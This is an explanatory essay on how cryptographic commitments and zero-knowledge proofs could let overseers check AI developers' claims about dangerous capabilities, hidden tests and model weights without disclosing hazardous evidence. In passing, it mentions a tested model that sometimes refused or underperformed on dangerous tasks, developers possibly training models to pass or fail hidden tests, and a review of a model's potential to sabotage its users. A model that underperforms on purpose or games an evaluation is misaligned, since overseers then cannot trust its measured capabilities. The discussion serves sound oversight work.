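# Verifying claims about AI systems without revealing hazardous knowledge

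## Why would an overseer check a claim without seeing the evidence?

Companies that build advanced AI systems may claim that an answer is right, that a system cannot help anyone build a weapon, or that the system on sale is the same one the testers examined. Regulators, customers and outside researchers want to check such claims, normally by looking at the evidence. In a few fields the evidence is itself dangerous, because a thief could use a working cyberattack or a weapon recipe. Cryptographers have methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and researchers have started to apply them to AI. These methods seem promising, but it is unclear how much of the problem they solve.

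A case from September 2026 shows the difficulty. The American company Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, assesses the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. "CB-2" concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, says a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1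 capabilities and judges, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2.

The developer says that its model can help with one dangerous task and cannot help enough with another. The obvious way to check both claims is to read the help the model gives. Anthropic had a panel of specialists do roughly that. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored the results from 0 to 4 for how much the model added and from 0 to 3 for how feasible the plan was. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2, which on the panel's scale means specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic published the scores but withheld the scenarios. That seems right, but it means readers cannot find out why the chemists disagreed.

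Two months later, on 9 November, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, and again placed it below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. In one exercise, graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but outsiders don't know whether a 5 would have put the model over the threshold.

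### What there is to hide, and who holds it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Inference means running a finished model to get an answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an automatic way of grading the answers. A dangerous-capability audit is an outside examination of whether a model can give serious help with, for example, biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

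An auditor who asked to see everything would be asking for three separate secrets. The most obvious is the hazardous answer that the model produced, which is usually held by the developer and the expert who prompted the model. In computer security, the answer may be a ready-to-run attack program. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is by being able to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The natural evidence of that ability is a set of working attacks on systems that people depend on.

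There may also be reason to hide the test questions and their answer key, which domain experts write and an evaluator or the developer keeps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that such question sets, or benchmarks, made up around 40% of the biological-risk tests Anthropic described in its model cards, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For most subjects, researchers publish their benchmarks. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) points out that publishing questions about bioterrorism with their correct answers would amount to publishing an FAQ on the subject. An evaluator also has a reason to hide the test from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass or fail it.

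The weights are the developer's most commercially valuable secret, and protecting them also matters for safety. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, some of which are outside the weights, such as the filters for dangerous requests. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without those filters and retrain it to stop refusing. In the policy that defines the two weapon thresholds, Anthropic therefore also recommends that developers make a strong case against misuse through stolen weights, as well as through the product.

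These secrets are often held by different parties who don't want to share them. For example, an evaluator may have a hidden test and a developer hidden weights, but running the test requires both.

### Why an honest reader is still a risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information. This matters to an overseer because checking a dangerous answer shows which parts are true, which makes the answer more dangerous. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1, for example, told Anthropic of scaling errors of whole orders of magnitude, and of yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. A thief who stole that text would not know which parts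 to believe unless an inspector had marked the correct ones.

Bostrom also distinguishes several forms of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, since a capable team can work out the details from the general approach, or sometimes just from learning that the thing can be done. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one item among many that are already public, because attackers often don't know where to search. Withholding a recipe deals with the data hazard but does much less about the other two, and an overseer's verdict can add to them. An attacker who hears that "this model gives working help with this class of weapon" learns which model to steal and which class to try. No method of proof can remove that leak, because the verdict is what the overseer set out to learn. The overseer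 can only choose a claim coarse enough to be safe to announce.

Even honest readers can leak the evidence through a theft, a careless message or a misjudged conversation. If each reader independently has a probability *p* of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the risk is just under 10% for ten readers and about 39% for fifty. The 1% is only an illustration, and real readers are not independent (they may share a file server), but the risk still rises with the number of readers. Nobody can take the knowledge back after a leak. Bostrom adds that knowing something can make a person a target, so even a scrupulous inspector may attract people who want the information.

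Access also tends to grow through ordinary business. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people working through the company's human-feedback platforms used its models without the biological-weapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026. These people were giving feedback on the models' answers, not working as auditors, and the article's figures cover all conversations, not just dangerous ones. Still, the figures show how many people can gain access before anyone has decided that so many should have it.

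Suitable readers are hard to find partly because the experts who can judge a weapon protocol are also the people who could do most with it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge a model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward, so a lay inspector who reads the protocol learns little about whether it works.

### What exactly is being claimed

In cryptography, the party that must show a claim is true is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. Here the developer is usually the prover and the overseer is the verifier, but an evaluator who claims that a hidden test is fair and correctly marked is also a prover. What the prover must show depends on the kind of claim.

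One kind of claim is that a particular answer is correct, such as that a program breaks into a certain system or that a procedure yields a certain compound. A computer can often check the program, but checking the procedure may require a laboratory, or at least an expert's opinion. This difference greatly affects what anyone can prove.

Another kind of claim is that a model has or lacks a capability. Inability is harder to show, because a single good answer is strong evidence that a model can do something, while a hundred bad answers may only mean that the testers asked badly. Claims of inability therefore depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. In the September tests the model's refusals interfered, so Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version with the safeguards trained out. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed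 on a small share of the dangerous tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

The third kind of claim is about the weights: that they are the ones the auditors tested, that two products share them, or that the developer did not train them on certain data. The other kinds of claim depend on these. For example, the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons generally used the earlier version, which Anthropic describes as representative of the final one. Anyone who accepts their scores as evidence about the released model also accepts that description without having seen either set of weights.

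### Whom people trust at present

The simplest arrangement is to take the developer's word. This exposes nothing new, but it requires the public to trust a company that gains from a reassuring result and decides what goes into its own reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting framework, STREAM, to see what the companies had included and left out about their chemical and biological tests. Even a full report has limits, because public information rarely lets an outsider see the precise conditions of a test or tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

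Brundage and colleagues regard many of the details as legitimately confidential, so they want independent auditors to see the private material and publish conclusions, much as financial auditors do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already does something similar. It read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and its public review covers both the redactions and the argument (METR, 2026). Two months later it used non-public material again to review Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). This arrangement requires the public to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and the developer to trust its discretion. When the material is hazardous, everyone also relies on the reviewer's computer security, because a small nonprofit that holds weapon protocols is a tempting target for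 hackers.

Governments can send inspectors with security clearance, who read the material in a guarded room and report only a verdict. Fewer people then see the material, and those who do can be prosecuted for leaking it. But the public has to trust the state that vetted the inspectors, and the developer has to trust that the state will not pass on or exploit what the inspectors learn. Rival countries are unlikely to trust each other in either way.

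All these arrangements depend on trusting people, and all but the first let more people see the evidence. The cryptographic alternative is meant to replace as much of that trust as possible with mathematics that anyone can check.

### Fixing a secret without showing it

The basic tool is the hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute it, and the same input always gives the same output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives an output of 64 characters. The output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and is just as different in the rest. The only known practical way to recover an unknown input from its output is to guess inputs and hash each guess. No one knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so a hash works as a fingerprint of its input. Websites store hashes of passwords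 so that someone who steals the list does not get the passwords directly. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. Bricman proposed treating the answers to dangerous test questions in the same way.

A fingerprint alone is not enough to hide a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose an overseer wants a developer to fix the model's answer to a multiple-choice question before anyone reveals the key. The answer is B, and the developer publishes the hash of "B". The overseer hashes A, B, C and D, compares, and has the answer in an instant. So the developer first picks a long random string *r*, attaches the answer *m* to it, and publishes

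*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The value *c* is a commitment. Later the developer can open it by revealing *r* and *m*, and the overseer hashes them and checks that the result is *c*.

A commitment must be hiding and binding. Hiding means that *c* reveals nothing useful about *m*. If *r* is 128 random bits, an overseer testing the guess "B" would have to try it with up to 2^128 different strings, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion tries a second. Binding means that the developer cannot change the answer afterwards. To pass off C as the original choice, the developer would have to find another string *r*′ for which H(*r*′ ‖ C) also equals *c*, so that two inputs have the same fingerprint.

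Both guarantees assume limits on computing power, and at least one of them always must. An overseer with unlimited computing power could try every possible *r* with every possible answer. If only one answer produces *c*, the overseer has found the secret, and the hiding fails. If several answers produce it, a developer with the same computing power could open the commitment to any of them, and the binding fails. In practice, a well-chosen hash function makes both attacks infeasible.

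A developer can commit to an entire model in the same way, by hashing a random string together with the file of weights and publishing the 64-character result. The developer then cannot swap in a different model and claim that it is the one behind the commitment. But the only way described so far to check a commitment is to open it, which gives the verifier the whole secret, whether that is a set of weights or a weapon recipe. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that the secret meets a stated condition without opening the commitment.

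## What does it mean to prove a claim and reveal nothing else?

An ordinary proof usually gives away more than the fact it proves. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road map allows a round trip visiting every town exactly once is to draw the route, which reveals it to everyone who sees the drawing. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, asked how much of this extra knowledge a proof has to contain. They showed that, for one problem about numbers, it can contain essentially none. Cryptographers still use their definition of such a proof in much the same form.

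They started by broadening the definition of a proof to include proofs "explained in class". A book has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer can wait for the audience to ask. The verifier in their model asks questions, chosen partly at random, and has a tiny chance of accepting a falsehood. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson report in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that these concessions are necessary. If the prover sends only one message, or if the chance of error must be exactly zero, then zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems that the verifier could solve without help.

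### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Both parties can see the statement, *x*. The witness, *w*, is the secret evidence that makes it true. A relation *R* is the rule that connects them, with *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1 if *w* is good evidence for *x* and 0 otherwise. For the road map, *x* is the map, *w* is a route, and *R* checks that the route follows the roads and visits each town once. The prover claims that there is some *w* for which *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1. A computer must be able to evaluate *R* quickly, even if finding *w* is very hard. Computer scientists call the class of problems with such a rule NP.

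The prover *P* has *x* and *w*, and the verifier *V* has only *x*. They exchange messages, and at the end *V* outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The notation ⟨*P*(*w*), *V*⟩(*x*) denotes this verdict. A proof system must satisfy two conditions.

Completeness: if *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1, then Pr[⟨*P*(*w*), *V*⟩(*x*) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε(*n*).

Soundness: if no *w* satisfies *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1, then for every prover *P**, Pr[⟨*P**, *V*⟩(*x*) = 1] ≤ ε(*n*).

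Here *n* is the length of *x*, and ε(*n*) is negligible, meaning that as *n* grows it eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c* for every constant *c*. Because *P** can be any cheating strategy, the verifier relies only on the randomness of its own coin tosses and does not have to trust the prover or know what program the prover is running.

Learning nothing is harder to define. Goldwasser and colleagues separated knowledge from information. A thousand random bits contain a lot of information, but they give the recipient no knowledge, because the recipient could have tossed a coin a thousand times. A message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient could not have done alone. They illustrate this with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversations unaided, the call would convey no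 knowledge. If the reporter could do so with probability 1/4, the officer may reveal some knowledge, but at most two bits.

The reporter at the typewriter became the simulator, an efficient procedure *S* that gets *x* but not *w*.

Zero knowledge: for every efficient verifier *V** there is an efficient simulator *S* such that, for every true statement *x*, View(*V**) ≈ *S*(*x*).

View(*V**) is everything the verifier sees during the session, including its own random bits. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two with more than negligible success.

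The definition covers every efficient verifier because a proof that reveals nothing else to an honest verifier can still leak information to a dishonest one. In an example from Goldreich and colleagues, the prover wants to show that two networks of dots and lines are different, rather than the same network with the dots relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one, relabels its dots at random and sends it to the prover, who must say which one it was. A prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right 30 times in a row is about one in a billion. An honest verifier learns nothing else, since it already knew each answer. But a dishonest verifier could send a third network and find out which of the two it matches. To prevent this, the verifier must first show that it knows how its network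 was made, without revealing which one it started from.

### Three colours

The standard example also comes from Goldreich and colleagues. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each dot one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. The graph is *x*, the colouring is *w*, and *R* checks each edge. Checking is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a colouring for every large graph that has one.

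Take four dots, A, B, C and D, with edges AB, BC, CA and CD. The prover's secret colouring makes A red, B green, C blue and D red. One round goes as follows.

1. The prover shuffles the names of the colours at random. Suppose red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green. The prover commits to the new colour of each dot separately, for example with *c*_A = H(*r*_A ‖ blue), and sends the four commitments.
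2. The verifier picks one of the *m* edges at random, say CD.
3. The prover opens the commitments at the two ends by revealing *r*_C with "green" and *r*_D with "blue".
4. The verifier recomputes both hashes and checks that the colours are allowed and different. If anything is wrong, it rejects.

They repeat this many times, and the prover uses a new shuffle and new random strings in every round. An honest prover always passes, so the protocol is complete.

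The example also shows soundness if we add the edges AD and BD. Every dot then touches every other, so *m* = 6 and three colours are no longer enough. Whatever the prover commits to, at least one edge will have matching ends or a colour that isn't allowed, and because the commitments are binding, the prover cannot change the colours after hearing the question. The verifier therefore catches a cheat with probability at least 1/6 in each round, or at least 1/*m* for a graph with *m* edges. A cheat survives *k* rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*k*. For 100 edges and 2,000 rounds, that is 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. Goldreich and colleagues use *m*² rounds, which makes the chance less than e^−*m*. For 100 edges, that means 10,000 rounds and a chance of less than 4 in 10^44.

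The prover shuffles the colours before each round so that the verifier can't match colours across rounds. Otherwise, the verifier could ask about one edge after another and piece the whole colouring together. With the shuffle, each round shows only two different colours chosen at random, with all six ordered pairs equally likely.

### Building the simulator

This explanation assumes that the verifier picks edges at random. A dishonest verifier might study the commitments first and choose its edge accordingly, perhaps by a rule that nobody has thought of. To account for this, Goldreich and colleagues built a simulator that works with any efficient verifier's program. The simulator has the graph but no colouring, and it produces each round like this.

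1. It picks an edge at random, and two different colours at random for its ends.
2. It commits to those two colours, and to the dummy value 0 at every other dot.
3. It gives the commitments to the verifier's program and reads off which edge the program asks about.
4. If that is the edge it picked, it opens the two commitments and keeps the round. If not, it throws the attempt away, rewinds the verifier's program to its state before the round, and starts again from step 1.

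About one in *m* attempts succeeds, where *m* is the number of edges. With 100 edges, imitating all 2,000 rounds takes around 200,000 attempts, which is little work for a computer.

The unopened commitments in a real session contain the rest of a valid colouring, and those in the imitation contain zeros. Otherwise the two records look the same. A test that could distinguish them could also distinguish a commitment to 0 from a commitment to a colour, which the hiding property of the commitments makes infeasible. For the same reason, the verifier's choice of edge cannot depend noticeably on where the simulator put its two colours. So whatever the verifier could work out from the real session, it could also work out from an imitation made without knowing the secret.

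Anyone can fake a record of the exchange, but the exchange itself can still convince the verifier, because a simulator can discard its failures and a prover cannot. A film might show someone correctly calling fifty coin tosses in a row. The film proves nothing to a stranger, because an editor may have cut the misses, but the person who tossed the coins knows there were none and so has good reason to be impressed. Similarly, the verifier knows that the commitments arrived before it chose an edge, that it chose at random, and that the prover never got a second try.

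An overseer who has taken part in such a session cannot use the record to convince a minister, a court or another government, because the record could have been faked. A developer might welcome that, but it is awkward for a regulator who has to justify decisions in public.

Goldreich and colleagues point out that their protocol stays zero-knowledge even when the verifier starts with extra information *z*. After the session, the verifier can efficiently compute only what it could already have computed from *x* and *z*. Someone who already has half a recipe gets no help with the other half from the session, apart from learning that *x* is true, which can itself be useful to an attacker.

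### From one puzzle to every checkable claim

Graph colouring matters here because every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A program that evaluates *R* is a long series of simple logical steps. A standard procedure turns those steps into a 3-SAT formula, a list of conditions that must all hold at once, each involving three true-or-false variables. Another turns the formula into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the formula has a solution. Both parties translate *x* into the graph, the prover translates *w* into a colouring, and they run the protocol above.

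Every statement in NP therefore has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical outputs. Goldreich states this condition for the theorem in *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation*. The prover needs only ordinary computing power once it has *w*. A developer could thus prove that it has an input that crashes a certain program, because the input can be checked by running the program for a fixed number of steps. The graph would be extremely large, though, and practical systems work more directly on the computation.

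Impagliazzo and Yung soon announced a broader result, that every problem with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one under the same assumption. Ben-Or, Goldreich and others published a proof in 1988, as Goldreich and colleagues recount. Interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, an equality that Lance Fortnow uses in the Computational Complexity blog post *Open No More* (2026). PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a certain kind of board game on a very large board. The prover for such a problem may need enormous computing power, since there may be no short witness it could use instead. A developer with secret evidence is nearly always in a simpler situation, where *R* is a quick check on a *w* that it already has.

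The theorem has one demanding condition: *R* must be a program, so it does not cover a claim that only a laboratory can check.

### Showing that the prover has the secret

Soundness guarantees only that a witness exists, which can be almost useless. Suppose a developer has published a commitment *c* to its model's weights and claims that the weights have some property. If the proof shows only existence, it establishes that some random string *r* and some weights *W* with the property satisfy H(*r* ‖ *W*) = *c*. If H is SHA-256, it has 2^256 possible outputs, and there are vastly more possible pairs of strings and weights. Almost any *c* will therefore have such a pair, called an opening, even if the developer's real model lacks the property and nobody could ever find the opening. The overseer wants to know that the developer has such an opening.

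*How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes a zero-knowledge proof as strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it. Cryptographers define "knows" precisely using an extractor, an efficient procedure that can run the prover's program, rewind it and run it again. A protocol is a proof of knowledge if the extractor can obtain a valid *w* from any prover that convinces the verifier with non-negligible probability.

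For three-colouring, the extractor runs the prover's program until it has sent its commitments, asks about the first edge and notes the two colours. It then rewinds the program to just after the commitments, asks about the second edge, and repeats this for all *m* edges. If every answer is valid, the colours together make a complete colouring, because the commitments are binding and so each dot has the same colour in every run. If some answer is invalid, a real verifier would have caught the prover with probability at least 1/*m*. A prover that reliably passes round after round must therefore have a colouring or be able to compute one.

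This does not contradict zero knowledge, because a real verifier cannot rewind the prover, but the prover's engineers have to make sure of that. If a developer ran its proving software on a machine that the overseer could restore to an earlier snapshot, the software might reuse the same random strings, and the overseer could then collect the colouring edge by edge, as the extractor does.

### Proofs in a single message

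Two thousand rounds of questions are a nuisance. The verifier has to be online, and each new verifier needs a new session. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to do without the conversation, which works whenever the verifier's only contribution is random choices. The prover prepares the commitments for all *k* rounds, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, and computes

*e* = H(*x* ‖ *a*₁ ‖ … ‖ *a*ₖ).

The prover stretches *e* into a longer string that names one edge for each round, opens the commitments at those edges, and publishes all the commitments along with these openings. Anyone can recompute *e* and check the openings. The prover cannot steer the selection towards edges that would hide cheating, because changing even one commitment changes *e* unpredictably.

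However, a cheat can now retry in private. In a live session, a 2-in-a-billion chance of cheating successfully is reassuring because the verifier will notice the first failure. A cheat working alone can change a commitment, hash again and repeat until the questions miss every bad edge. That takes about 540 million tries on average, or nine minutes at a million tries a second. Designers therefore aim for a chance of about one in 2^128, which requires about 8,830 rounds for a graph of 100 edges.

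The argument for security also treats H as if its outputs were truly random, but a real hash function is a fixed public program. In 2025 cryptographers exploited this difference to attack a widely studied proof system that uses the Fiat-Shamir step. They could construct, for any hash function the system used, a program for which a dishonest prover could prove a false output. Their programs were contrived, but an overseer still has reason to scrutinize any program that the prover was free to write.

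Unlike the record of a live session, a Fiat-Shamir proof convinces everyone who checks it. The simulator for such a proof works in an idealised world where it can choose what H outputs. Without this idealisation, one-message zero-knowledge proofs exist only for easy problems. The simulator picks the edges first, prepares colours for only those edges, and then sets H's output to select them. Nobody can do this with the real SHA-256, so a published proof is hard to fake. Many modern systems combine the Fiat-Shamir step with specialised encodings to produce a zkSNARK, a short, one-message zero-knowledge proof that takes less time to check than the original computation took to run.

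### How long the secret stays safe

Zero knowledge comes in three strengths, depending on how closely the simulator's imitation matches the real view. In perfect zero knowledge, the two have exactly the same probability distribution. In statistical zero knowledge, the distributions differ by a negligible amount, so even unlimited computing power barely helps tell them apart. In computational zero knowledge, the distributions may be very different, but no efficient test can tell them apart.

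Three-colouring with ordinary commitments is only computationally zero-knowledge, meaning that the secret stays hidden only while some mathematical problem remains too hard to solve. Every round gives the verifier a full colouring hidden in commitments. Someone could store these and, if anyone ever learns to open them, recover the colouring and the secret it encodes. For many uses this hardly matters, since a password will have changed in thirty years, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous will probably still work.

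A perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof hides the secret even from someone with unlimited computing power. The hardest problems in NP have no such proofs that are also sound against provers with unlimited computing power, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder classes of problems, collapses to one of its lower levels, which few theorists expect. Designers can instead use an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Goldreich and colleagues report that Brassard and others showed that every NP statement has a perfect zero-knowledge argument if factoring large numbers is hard. Someone who learns to factor in 2040 could then forge new proofs, but could not read the secret in a record from 2026 or cheat in a session that has ended.

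That trade-off seems much better for hazardous knowledge, because the overseer needs soundness on the day of the check, while the secret may have to last for decades. With hash commitments, the choice can depend on the length of the random string *r*. If *r* has 128 bits, there are so few possible inputs that a 256-bit commitment almost certainly fits only one colour, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it. If *r* has 512 bits and the hash function behaves like a random one, each colour has about 2^256 strings that fit the same commitment, so even that attacker could not tell which colour the prover chose. The longer string adds 48 bytes of data for each commitment that the prover opens.

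*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) avoids hardness assumptions altogether by letting the verifier question two provers who cannot communicate with each other, like a detective with two suspects in separate rooms. Every NP statement then has a perfect zero-knowledge proof, which no advance in mathematics can undo. The overseer would instead have to be sure that two of the developer's computers did not exchange messages during the session.

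### What the breakthroughs of 2026 changed

These distinctions gained practical importance in October 2026, when AI models refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It held that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs only about 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, and that Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Newspapers saw a threat to encryption. For example, FAZ's *OpenAI-KI widerlegt Exponential Time Hypothesis* reported that if the hypothesis held, at least some encryption would be extremely laborious to crack.

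Zero-knowledge proofs did not depend on that hypothesis. They need one-way functions, which must be hard to reverse on typical outputs, while the hypothesis was about the hardest formulas. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and it may be no improvement for formulas of realistic size. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then a formula with 65,536 variables has log *n* = 16, log log *n* = 4 and √log *n* = 4. The exponent is then *n*, so the algorithm does no better than trying every combination. The exponent would not fall to half of *n* until the formula had 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such formulas.

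Translating the problem into 3-SAT makes an attacker's job harder. A formula that describes SHA-256 needs tens of thousands of variables to track the intermediate steps, whereas someone guessing a 128-bit string only has to search 128 bits. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm also brings nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman, because turning them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

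A practical proof that P = NP would mean that anyone who can check a solution quickly can also find one quickly. One-way functions would then not exist, and every secret that depended on them would be exposed. AI has not settled whether P = NP. Fortnow wrote in November that he still expects a solution to the problem to need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

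A fast way to factor large numbers would damage some of these proofs more directly. Proofs that use only hash functions would be unaffected. For proofs that rely on factoring being hard, the damage depends on what that difficulty protects. Goldreich and colleagues mention a commitment scheme that relies on it to keep the contents hidden, so fast factoring would expose old records. Brassard's arguments rely on it only to stop the prover from cheating, so old secrets would stay hidden.

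The soundness of many zkSNARKs depends on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break these curves, and Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* reports that Google has found a way to do it with fewer resources for the common 256-bit size. To keep the details from attackers, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that its quantum circuit exists instead of the circuit itself.

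None of this breaks a well-designed proof today. But the main evidence for any hardness assumption is that skilled people have tried and failed to refute it. The exponential-time hypothesis survived such attempts for 27 years before models from two companies refuted it within days of each other. A long record of failed attacks is probably weaker evidence than it was a few years ago, which is a good reason to choose statistical hiding when a leak would be irreversible.

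### Claims about AI as relations

To use any of these tools, the parties must first write the claim as a relation. The table shows relations for one claim about an answer, one about a capability and one about weights. A zero-knowledge proof protects only *w*. Everything in *x* is public, and the verifier also learns that *x* is true. The capability example assumes that one party holds both the weights and the test, which is often not the case. It also covers only the score on a single test. The claim that a model cannot do something, however anyone asks, is much stronger, and nobody knows how to write it as a relation a computer can check.

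| Claim | Public statement *x* | Hidden witness *w* | *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1 when | What the statement itself discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This attack program works | The target software and a checking program | The attack program | The checking program accepts the attack | A working attack on this target exists, and the prover has it |
| This model scores below the pass mark on a hidden test | Commitments to the weights and to the test with its answer key; the marking rule; the pass mark | The weights, the questions, the key and the random strings | Both commitments open correctly and the model's score is below the pass mark | The model fell short on this test; usually also the test's subject and length |
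| Two products share the same weights | One commitment for each product | The weights and the two random strings | Both commitments open to the same weights | The products run on one model, so a finding about one set of weights applies to the other |

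## Can an answer be shown to be correct without being disclosed?

A developer can prove in zero knowledge that a secret answer is correct only if a program can check it. This program, which serves as the relation *R*, takes the public claim and the secret answer, runs for a limited time, and accepts or rejects. An overseer should therefore first ask how anyone would find out whether the answer is right. If the only way is to try it in a laboratory, cryptography cannot help much.

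### Which answers a program can check

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Finding a proof may take years, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules, regardless of who or what found the proof.

A circuit is a fixed list of elementary operations that computes some function, such as adding two numbers. A program can check it by running it on many inputs and comparing the results with the correct outputs. If there are too many inputs to try them all, a random sample can show that the circuit is right on nearly all of them.

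A program can also check many attacks on software by running a copy of the target on the secret input and looking for a result that only a successful attack could produce. For example, the checker can put a random password where ordinary users of the target cannot read it, and accept the attack if the target prints the password. The developer must commit to the attack before the checker picks the password. Otherwise the developer could pass by typing the password into a program that repeats what it receives. Even a fair test shows only that the attack works on this copy with these settings, and a bank, for instance, may run a different version behind a firewall.

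A procedure for making a compound is harder to prove correct, because testing it requires an experiment. Whether a reaction gives the stated yield depends on impurities, temperature and the skill of the person doing it, none of which a program can observe. A program could still check that the units convert properly and that no step produces more material than went in. Such checks might catch some of the scaling errors that reviewers found in Mythos 5.1's plans. But the proof would establish only that the procedure had passed these checks, and it could still fail in the laboratory.

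A chemistry simulation could replace the experiment, but the overseer would then have to trust the simulation. A language model that grades procedures is also a program, so it could be used instead, but a proof would show only that the model gave the procedure a passing grade. That grade could be wrong if the model is poor at chemistry.

Alternatively, three experts could read the procedure and sign it digitally. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The developer could then prove that three people on an approved list had signed the hidden text, without revealing which three. Keeping the experts anonymous would protect them from people who want the procedure, but three more people would have read it, and the overseer would still depend on the experts' judgement.

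So these proofs suit claims about cyberattacks much better than claims about biological or chemical weapons, where the most important part of the check usually happens outside a computer.

### Running the checker on a secret input

A zero-knowledge virtual machine lets a developer write the checker in an ordinary programming language and prove that it ran correctly on a secret input. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, illustrates this with a program that reads two private numbers and publishes their sum. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the verifier gets the output 5 and a proof that the program produced it, but cannot tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

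The hidden numbers could even have been 6 and 4,294,967,295. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum that is too large starts again from zero, like a car's odometer. A verifier who assumes that the hidden numbers add up to 5 in the usual sense has misread the program. The same misreading could do real damage with a longer checker, because the proof covers exactly what the program does, including what its programmers overlooked.

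Google used a virtual machine called SP1, from the company Succinct Labs, in a case from March 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, describe how it produces a proof. In outline, the stages are:

1. The developer compiles the checker into instructions for a simple processor. A short verification key identifies these instructions, so a verifier who has the source code can compile it and see whether the key matches.
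2. The developer runs the checker on the secret input. SP1 records the state of the processor at every step, which gives a very long table.
3. SP1 expresses the processor's rules as equations between neighbouring rows. After an "add" instruction, for example, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs.
4. SP1 cuts the table into pieces of about four million instructions and proves that the equations hold in each. It then proves that these proofs are valid, which combines them into one.
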